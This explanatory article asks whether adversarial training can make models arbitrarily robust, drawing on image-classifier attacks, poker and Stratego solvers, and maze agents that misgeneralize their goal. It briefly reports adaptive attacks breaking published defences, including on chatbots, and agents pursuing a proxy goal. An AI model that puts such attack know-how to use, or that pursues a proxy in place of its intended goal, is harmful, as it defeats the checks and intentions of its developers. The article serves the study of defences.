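# Can adversarial training make a model arbitrarily robust?

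## The question and the five conditions a yes depends on

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on the inputs it handles worst. An adversary, either a person or a program, searches for inputs on which the model fails. The developer trains the model on those inputs with the right answers, then has the adversary search for failures in the retrained model. Researchers worked out the method on image classifiers in the 2010s, and developers have since applied it to game-playing programs and chatbots.

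Adversarial training usually makes a model more robust, but nobody has settled how far it can go. Training across a wide enough range of situations against a strong enough adversary might in principle produce a model that nobody can exploit. Some theorems support this possibility and others count against it, and results in practice have been discouraging. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, judged that even robustness to tiny changes in an image remains largely unsolved after a decade of research.

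### How the training loop runs

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could change an image classifier's answer by altering the image so slightly that a person saw no difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Much of what a neural network does is multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, a sum over $n$ pixels with weights of average size $m$ moves by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$. On a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and weights of size 0.1, the sum moves by 19.6. Random shifts of the same size would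 mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 0.7.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the same idea to a whole network. It computes how quickly the model's error would rise as each pixel changes, then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error.

The training loop starts with this attack. The adversary takes a training image, say a handwritten 3, and alters it so that the current model misclassifies it. The altered image then needs a label. Goodfellow and colleagues kept the original's label, so the altered 3 still counted as a 3. Next, the training algorithm adjusts the model to lower its error on the altered image. In their experiments, it gave equal weight to the error on the original image. The adversary then makes new alterations, because those that fooled the old model may no longer fool the new one.

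A network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of test digits altered in this way, and adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random changes of the same size, and the error was still 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. The gain therefore came from training on inputs chosen to cause errors, since extra variety alone made almost no difference.

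### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of the loop as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label. The pair comes from the distribution of cases the model will meet, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The adversary makes a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes.

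In the formula, the adversary picks the allowed change to each input that produces the largest loss. Training looks for the parameters that make the average of these losses over all inputs as small as possible. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the robust error, which is how often the model is wrong when the adversary picks the worst allowed version of each input.

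A near-zero loss at the worst allowed change amounts to a guarantee, because the loss at every other allowed change can be no higher. This includes changes from attacks that nobody has invented yet, which makes the approach more ambitious than defending against a list of known attacks.

Adversarial training requires solving the inner problem, for which Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. This method takes many small steps in the direction of higher loss and returns to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set $\mathcal{S}$. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The searches ended in different places but at very similar losses, which suggested that a much worse input would be hard to find. For the outer problem they relied on Danskin's theorem, which implies that adjusting the model to do better on the worst input also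 lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions, since they are not smooth and the attack finds the worst input only approximately, but the worst-case loss still kept falling in the experiments. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the trained network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried.

That figure applies only to the attacks they ran. As the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out, a gradient search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Any failure it finds is real, but it can miss others, so finding none does not prove that the model is safe.

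### What the adversary may do

The guarantee covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. That set, together with what the adversary knows about the model, makes up the threat model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted a broad definition of an adversarial example: an input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. The change need not be small, and the attacker need not start from an existing input. They sorted threat models by how much freedom the attacker has. Under the tightest rule, the attacker receives an image and may alter it only in ways that no person can detect. A looser rule requires only that the content be preserved. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop it or film it off a television screen to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate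 those changes. Under the loosest rule, the attacker may submit any input.

Most work on image classifiers has studied small-perturbation robustness, where an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ or must keep the total change under some limit. The limit is easy to state and lets researchers compare methods. Unrestricted robustness has no such limit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously agreed showed a bird, or unanimously agreed showed a bicycle. A defending model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It had to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly, so that it could not win by always abstaining, and it lost if it made a single confident mistake on an attacker's picture. The main prize was for the first defence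 to survive 90 days.

Some authors use the word more narrowly. The definition in *SCOOTER* (2025), for example, still starts from an original image and requires the altered version to keep its meaning. The wide sense is the relevant one for chatbots. Rando and colleagues say researchers almost always let the attacker write any prompt, because any prompt might draw out a forbidden answer.

Robustness also depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender trains, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them, as Gilmer and colleagues observed. Releasing the model reverses the order, because adversarial training is over and the model is fixed, so a later attacker can study it for as long as necessary. Such adaptive attacks, which are designed against the defended model itself, have broken more than 50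 defences from leading machine-learning venues, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

### What "arbitrarily robust" could mean

For a classifier, "arbitrarily robust" naturally means having a robust error as close to zero as we like. But robust error is an average. If it is 1%, an attacker given a random image will fail 99 times in 100, while one who can choose the image will pick one that works and succeed every time. If the threat model allows any input at all, the measure becomes all or nothing, because the attacker can use the same bad input on every attempt.

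The corresponding measure for a game is exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a fixed strategy beyond the value of the game (what each side can expect when both play perfectly). In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero. A player who always throws rock loses one point per round to an opponent who always throws paper. A player who throws rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each loses an average of 0.1 points per round to the same opponent. Throwing each a third of the time brings exploitability to zero, because no opponent can expect to profit, though the player still loses individual rounds. Training against the best opponent worked by this measure for limit poker, but superhuman Go programs have stayed beatable after adversarial training.

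In a third sense, a model is robust if breaking it is impractical. Anyone could in theory break a cipher by guessing the key, but cryptographers accept this if the guessing would take more time than any attacker has. Mądry and colleagues made this comparison when they proposed robustness against every attack that relies on gradients, rather than every conceivable attack. The research nonprofit FAR.AI set a deliberately low bar of this kind in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It counted robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, and it would tolerate an attacker who could permanently trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade. Even so, its researchers gave a 35% chance that robustness is never solved, 45% that it is solved after transformative AI arrives, and 20% that it is solved before.

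Brown and colleagues wanted a model that makes no confident mistakes, not just one whose mistakes are hard to find, so their contest gave attackers the full code and parameters of every defence.

"In principle" means that data, computing power and the strength of the training adversary can all grow without bound. A yes would mean that for any tolerance, say one mistake in a billion, some finite amount of all three brings the model's robust error below it. The attacker the model faces after training may also gain resources, so the training adversary has to grow stronger to match.

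### Why patching cannot be enough

Adversarial training cannot find and fix every failure one by one, because there are too many possible inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A process that had corrected a billion prompts every second since the beginning of the universe would by now have covered fewer than one in $10^{67}$ of them. Even if only one prompt in $10^{30}$ caused a failure, there would be about $10^{64}$ failing prompts, and real prompts are often far longer than 20 tokens.

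Robustness therefore has to come from generalization, meaning that fixing one failure must also fix a vast number of others that the adversary never produced. This happens to some degree. Goodfellow and colleagues measured their 17.9% on test digits, which the network had not seen in training. But the generalization can be too narrow. Brown and colleagues noted, for instance, that defending a classifier against small changes to every pixel does not protect it against slight rotations of the picture.

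### The short argument for yes

There is nevertheless a short argument that the loop should succeed. If the adversary always finds the model's worst failure, and training always repairs it without undoing earlier repairs, then the process can stop only when the model has no failures left.

This leaves open whether the process ever stops. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) proves that it does under certain assumptions. The class of models being trained must contain one that is right on every allowed version of every input. The labels must be correct. The learner also needs a perfect attacker, which for any model and example either finds an allowed version the model gets wrong or certifies that none exists. The paper's simplest algorithm runs the attacker on each training example in turn, updates the model after every failure,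 and stops after a full pass with no failures.

The number of repairs cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the most mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The number of possible inputs does not appear in this bound. Suppose the right rule is a cut-off on a scale, with "no" below it and "yes" above, and the cut-off could lie in any of a million places. A learner that always guesses the middle of the remaining places eliminates about half of them with each mistake, so twenty repairs are enough, however many inputs there are. But if the cut-off can lie anywhere on a continuous line, the adversary can keep halving the gap forever. Montasser and colleagues showed that in general, with a perfect attacker, a class is robustly learnable against every possible set of changes exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

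I would be wrong to read this as a result about adversarial training as people practise it.

Montasser and colleagues say that a perfect attacker is generally intractable, even for simple sets of changes, and they knew of no formal guarantee that ordinary adversarial training yields models that withstand future attacks. The theory is still being developed. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses one representative model of adversarial training to study how many examples a robust classifier needs and how stable the result is.

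### The five conditions

The short argument makes five assumptions. A robust model must exist. Robustness on the finite set of examples used in training must carry over to new ones. The training algorithm must always repair the failures it is given, and the adversary must always find a failure if one exists. Someone must also know the right answer for each example being repaired.

- Existence: a robust model exists. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the adversary may change each by more than 0.5, it can turn any image into the same uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out. No classifier can then be right about both a grey 3 and a grey 7.
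- Data: there are enough examples. The loop may end with no failures left on 60,000 training digits, and the model may still fail on an altered version of the next digit somebody writes.
- Computation: training can reach the robust model. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks, when trained against a strong attack, ended up giving the same answer to every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. (A robust network of that size may not have existed either. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.)
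- Search: the adversary finds the failures that matter. When the same researchers trained networks on large changes from the one-step fast gradient sign attack, the networks adapted to the narrow set of alterations it produces and had no robustness to the many-step attack.
- Judgment: the judge, meaning whatever decides during training whether an answer was right, is correct on the inputs the adversary finds. Copying labels works while an altered 3 still looks like a 3. If the alteration makes it look like an 8, the copied label teaches the model a mistake.

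A larger budget helps directly with data, computation and search, because it provides more examples, more computing power and a better attack. A larger model may also satisfy the existence condition, but no budget removes a contradiction like the grey image. Judgment can even get worse as the adversary improves. The adversary looks for inputs on which the model and the judge disagree, and in some of those cases the model is right and the judge is wrong. Training then pushes the model away from a correct answer. This is a practical risk for language models, because the judge is often another model. According to Rando and colleagues, many such judges count any reply that is not a refusal as harmful, even when its content is harmless.

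Both difficulties are largely absent in games with fixed rules. The rules determine who won, so the judge makes no errors. A classical theorem also guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A strategy with zero exploitability therefore exists, and the remaining task is to find it.

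## Limit poker: a game where training against the best opponent worked

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player version of Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. Each player holds two private cards, and the two share up to five face-up cards. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a strategy that even a perfect opponent can barely beat.

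The game has about 319 trillion decision points, counting situations that the player to act cannot tell apart as one. Merging those that differ only by a symmetry, such as swapped suits, leaves 13.8 trillion. The largest simplified version of the game previously solved had 38 billion. The new program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself on 200 computers with 24 cores each. It made 1,579 passes through the entire game in 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core.

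The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play could not reliably reveal a weakness that small. They imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those roughly 61 million hands, the opponent can expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but luck gives that total a standard deviation of about 39,000. The opponent would have to win about 64,000 to show a real edge with 95% confidence.

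This standard suits a human opponent. A computer could play enough hands to detect the edge, but further training can make the edge smaller.

### Why low regret leads to an equilibrium

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' strategies, which may be random, and let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's expected winnings. In every finite two-player zero-sum game,

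$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v.$$

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the second responds with full knowledge of it. On the right, the order is reversed. By the theorem, both orders give the same value, $v$, which is the value of the game. This matters for robustness because an attacker who studies a finished model has the last move. In a game of this kind, moving last gives no advantage against the right strategy, even if the attacker knows every probability in it, as long as the attacker doesn't know the outcomes of the random choices in advance.

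Players can find such a strategy by keeping their regret low. Regret here is the gap between what a player earned over many rounds and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opposing moves. Suppose two players finish with average winnings $\bar u$ for the first player, average regrets of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and average strategies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. By the definition of regret,

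$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) \le \bar u + \epsilon_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_y u(\bar x, y) \ge \bar u - \epsilon_2.$$

The left-hand side of the first inequality is at least $v$, because a player who knows the opponent's strategy can always earn the value of the game. So $\bar u$ is at least $v-\epsilon_1$, and by the second inequality $\bar x$ earns at least $v-\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2$ against any opponent. The same reasoning works for $\bar y$. If both average regrets shrink towards zero, so does the exploitability of both average strategies.

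The guarantee limits losses and does not maximize winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even against someone who always throws rock.

### Regret matching by hand

Regret matching is a simple rule for keeping regret low. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy the player used. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, each with probability proportional to its total.

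Suppose two copies of the same learner play rock-paper-scissors and both start with rock. They tie. Paper would have won a point and scissors would have lost one, so the totals are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. Only paper's total is positive, so both copies play paper in round 2. This time scissors would have won and rock would have lost, so the totals become −1, 1 and 0, and both play paper again in round 3. Paper and scissors then each have a total of 1, so each copy chooses between them with equal probability in round 4. The table continues the calculation using expected winnings, with each triple in the order rock, paper, scissors.

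| Round | Current strategy | Total regrets after the round | Exploitability of the average strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −2, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | −1.5, −0.25, 1.75 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −1.25, 1.75 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, −2.25, 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.22, 0, 0.78 | 1.28, −2.81, 1.53 | 0.19 |
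| 12 | 1, 0, 0 | 2.36, −0.97, −1.39 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0, 1, 0 | −1.64, 3.03, −1.40 | 0.15 |

The current strategy keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The three totals always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, and the learner always leaves out at least one action. An opponent who knew the current strategy could therefore win at least a third of a point per round, no matter how long the training had run.

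The average strategy does converge. In this example, its exploitability equals the largest total regret divided by the number of rounds. The sum of the squares of the positive totals increases by at most 2 each round, so after $T$ rounds no total can exceed $\sqrt{2T}$. The exploitability is then at most $\sqrt{2/T}$, or 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds, but it approaches zero as $T$ grows.

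### From one decision to a whole game

Applying regret matching directly to poker would require keeping a total for every complete plan of play, and there are far too many plans. Even Leduc hold'em, a toy version with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than $10^{86}$ of them.

Counterfactual regret minimization keeps separate totals at each decision point instead. On every pass through the game, the algorithm calculates what each available action there would have earned if both players had followed their current strategies afterwards. It weights the result by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that point, assuming the player had tried to reach it. This assumption is why the method is called "counterfactual". The algorithm then updates the totals and applies regret matching at each point. The regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive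 regrets at all the decision points, so reducing each one separately is enough. Memory use grows only in proportion to the number of decision points.

Cepheus used a variant called CFR+, which resets any negative total to zero. An action that has done badly for a long time can therefore return as soon as it proves useful, without first offsetting a large negative total. The totals and the strategy would have filled 262 terabytes uncompressed, but Bowling and colleagues compressed them to about 11.

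Cepheus also departed from the theory. The theorem is about the average strategy, but Cepheus used the current one, because the researchers found that its exploitability regularly approached zero as well. They also computed the average, found it more exploitable, and discarded it. They were lucky that this worked in poker, because the rule doesn't guarantee it in general. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* (Cai and colleagues, 2023) showed numerically that the current strategy under the same rule can fail to converge even in a game with three actions per player. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that the current strategy of a newer variant converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum game that can be written as a table of payoffs.

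### How a classifier can go round in circles

Adversarial training for classifiers has no averaging step. The adversary attacks the latest model, and the next model learns from that attack. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this exchange can go on forever even for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results.

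Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in class A and −0.01 in class B, and the adversary may shift it by up to 0.02. Ordinary training gives the feature a positive weight, because higher values suggest class A. The adversary then shifts it down in class A and up in class B, so the averages become −0.01 and 0.01. Higher values now suggest class B, so the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the feature the other way, making the averages 0.03 and −0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

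In one experiment, Balcan and colleagues combined 2,000 weak features of this kind with one feature that the adversary could not reverse, which predicted the right class 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 0% on attacked ones.

The game does have an equilibrium, and the classifier in it is unique. The adversary shifts each weak feature by only 0.01, half of what it is allowed, so that the feature averages zero in both classes. The feature then carries no useful signal, so the classifier gives it zero weight. Balcan and colleagues came close to this solution by writing the worst attack as a formula in the weights and minimizing the loss under that attack directly. Each update then accounted for how the attack would change in response. Their classifier scored 70% on both ordinary and attacked inputs.

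Linear classifiers have such a formula, but neural networks in general do not. The proof of endless cycling also assumes that both sides find their best response every turn. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, alternating training was about as robust as the direct method when the classifier took one small step per turn. Its robust accuracy fell by 10% with a second step and by almost 20% with a third. Practical adversarial training usually makes small updates, which may be why it often avoids the worst of this problem. Balcan and colleagues' result still counts against the short argument that adversarial training can make a model arbitrarily robust, because the process never ends even though the adversary finds the worst attack and the model fully corrects for it every turn.

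### What poker had that other problems lack

Limit poker satisfies all five conditions. The existence and judgment conditions hold because the game's rules are fixed and finite. Training visited every decision point, so the strategy did not have to generalize from a sample. The regret bound guarantees that the computation will eventually succeed, and 900 core-years were enough.

The adversary's search was exact as well. Finding a best response normally means going through the entire game tree, and for limit hold'em this looked infeasible until 2011, when researchers found a much faster method. Before then, they could only compare programs by having them play each other. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in an extended version of the poker paper, showed how misleading that had been. They measured how much earlier programs lost to Cepheus and how much they would lose to a best response,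 in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750. The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than its predecessor did, but a best response could win far more from it.

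### Larger games and the latest Stratego results

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, has about $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed freezing the program under test and training an attacker against it with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The attacker's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more. On Leduc hold'em, where the exact best response can be computed, a neural-network attacker achieved 86% of the possible gain against a player that acts at random.

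The bound can be much looser than that, because an attacker that fails may be too weak to learn. Timbers and colleagues also trained attackers against their own chess program at several stages of its training. The attacker beat an early version but found no way to beat later ones, even though the program could not beat the stronger settings of the chess engine Stockfish. They suspected that the attacker never won a game and so had no successes to learn from.

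An attacker that succeeds is much more informative than one that fails. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in the fighting game Street Fighter, a newly trained attacker won about 94% of the time against an agent that had trained in a league of varied opponents.

Methods designed for poker may also lose their advantage once neural networks replace exact tables. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability for more than 7,000 training runs across five large games. They found that deep-learning methods built on counterfactual regret minimization did no better than generic reinforcement learning. Averaging a network's parameters is still useful, although it lacks the guarantee that regret theory gives to an average of strategies. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for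 Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found that a running average of their network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version. Their agent beat the two strongest human players of this strategy game 189–67 and 32–18.

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, compared with only 1,326 possible private hands for a hold'em player. The most successful poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which rules them out for Stratego. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained their program Ataraxos by self-play for less than $8,000. To prevent cycling, they pulled the program towards random play and scaled the size of each update with the strength of that pull. Both started large and shrank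 during training. When they relaxed the pull too quickly, the program lost much of its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. DeepMind's earlier program DeepNash faced an easier test online in 2022, when its opponents did not know they were playing a machine with a fixed strategy. DeepNash won 42 of those 50 games but lost to most of the top-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

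The result shows that one excellent player could not find a reliable weakness in 20 games. It does not measure exploitability, because a program can do well against strong opponents and still be highly exploitable, as with the 2009 poker program and the superhuman Go programs that lose to specially trained attackers. Sokota and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can train attackers against the same methods. A successful attacker would raise the lower bound on exploitability, but failed attempts, however many, would not give an upper bound like the one for Cepheus.

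## Maze agents: wide training sets against adversarially chosen ones

Unlike a poker program, which trains on the same game it will later play, most agents will meet situations that were missing from their training. Developers usually prepare them by making the training set as varied as they can. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with letting an adversary choose the training situations. Its main example is a simulated mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze.

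In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does as well there as one that has learned to go to the cheese. They behave differently only when the cheese is somewhere else. The corner-seeking mouse then finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated failures of this kind in 2022 and introduced the term goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

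### Levels, goals and regret

A level is one complete setting of the environment, which in the maze means the walls, the mouse's starting point and the position of the cheese. The true goal is the reward the designer intends, here for reaching the cheese. A proxy goal, such as a reward for reaching the corner, is a different reward that encourages much the same behaviour in most training levels.

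A level is distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly on the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, because every shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

Regret now applies to a single level $\theta$. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, its regret is

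$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that sits in the corner when it could reach the cheese has a regret close to 1. If walls completely cut the mouse off from the cheese, its regret is zero whatever it does, because no policy could have done better.

### What a wide training set permits

In domain randomization, the standard way to train on varied situations, the developer draws levels at random from a fixed distribution and trains the agent to raise its average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this can leave goal misgeneralization in place. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy loses more than $C$ of the true reward on it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. Training is imperfect, so it ends with a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$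 of the best possible. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may end with a policy that is perfect for the proxy in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true reward there.

Suppose that one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, that a mouse pursuing the proxy by always heading for the corner loses just over 0.5 on each such level, and that training gets within 0.01 of the best average. The mouse then loses about 0.0005 on average in training, a twentieth of that 0.01 margin. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, it loses just over 0.5 on average.

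The training set already included mazes that distinguish a corner-seeking mouse from the intended one, but they were too rare to matter. Adding more mazes of the usual kind would make them even rarer. To rule out the corner-seeking mouse, the developer would have to reduce the training error from 0.01 to about 0.0005 or make the distinguishing mazes more common.

The theorem shows only that training may end with such a policy. The outcome depends on what the learning algorithm tends to learn first.

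### What worst-case regret guarantees

An adversary can make the decisive levels more common without anyone having to know which they are. Minimax regret training looks for the policy that minimizes

$$\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any distribution over the available levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the policy's average regret on it. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on every distribution over those levels. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the mouse loses at most 0.01 in the deployment that cost the corner-seeking mouse more than 0.5.

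The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can take the best route in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on any levels the adversary picks. The adversary could pick the deployment levels, so the regret there is also at most 0.01. Conversely, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum worst-case regret.

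An error of 0.01 is a much stricter requirement here than under domain randomization, though, because it must hold on every level, not just on average. The theorem shows how much a developer would gain from such a policy, but not how to find one.

Two of the five conditions are assumptions here. The search condition requires an adversary that can produce distinguishing levels. If it can only make mazes with the cheese in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret on any of them. The judgment condition requires the reward to be right on the levels the adversary produces. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers often get rewards wrong in such unusual cases.

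An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee. If it always finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the worst, the policy is within $\varepsilon+\eta$ of optimal. In the example, an $\eta$ of 0.05 raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.06. But an adversary that never finds the distinguishing levels misses the worst regret by more than 0.5, so the bound exceeds 0.51, which is no better than what domain randomization gave.

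### Why the adversary should not simply make the agent fail

An adversary that simply looks for mazes where the mouse earns the least reward can succeed by walling off the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this kind of adversary, and in most of their training setups, around 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents could not handle even ordinary mazes.

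Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed regret as the remedy in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In unsupervised environment design, the developer specifies which parts of an environment can vary, and an algorithm chooses the settings to train on. Regret is hard to compute because it depends on the best possible reward in each level, which is usually unknown. Their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The adversary builds a maze, and both the agent in training (the protagonist) and the second agent (the antagonist) attempt it. The estimate is the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for widening this gap and the protagonist for closing it.

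The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, since both agents fail. Agents earn more for faster solutions, so the gap between their rewards is widest on the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues used the minimax theorem to show that the protagonist minimizes worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist are jointly playing their best response. Training may never get there. They tested the agents on two difficult mazes that a person had designed and that were not part of training:

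| How training chose its levels | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 0% |
| To minimize the agent's reward | 10% | 0% |
| To maximize estimated regret | 40% | 18% |

Choosing mazes by regret worked best, but the agent still failed in 60% of its attempts at one maze and 82% at the other, so it was far from robust. PAIRED's adversary also did worse than simpler methods that store high-regret levels and replay them. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED performed comparably to those methods after several changes, including rewarding the adversary and both agents for behaving more randomly.

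### The cheese experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theorems in three environments on 13-by-13 grids. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal was to reach the corner. Cheese on a Dish put the cheese and a dish on the same square in most training levels, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting them.

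The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay draws random levels and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for training. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, ACCEL could make edited copies of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

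Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough for them to generalize correctly. The agents that misgeneralized were still competent, since they did well on ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones. Both regret-based methods produced agents that generalized correctly in Cheese in the Corner at 1%, and some versions did so at much lower percentages.

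Training longer with domain randomization was a poor substitute for using regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when one level in 1,000 was a distinguishing level, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

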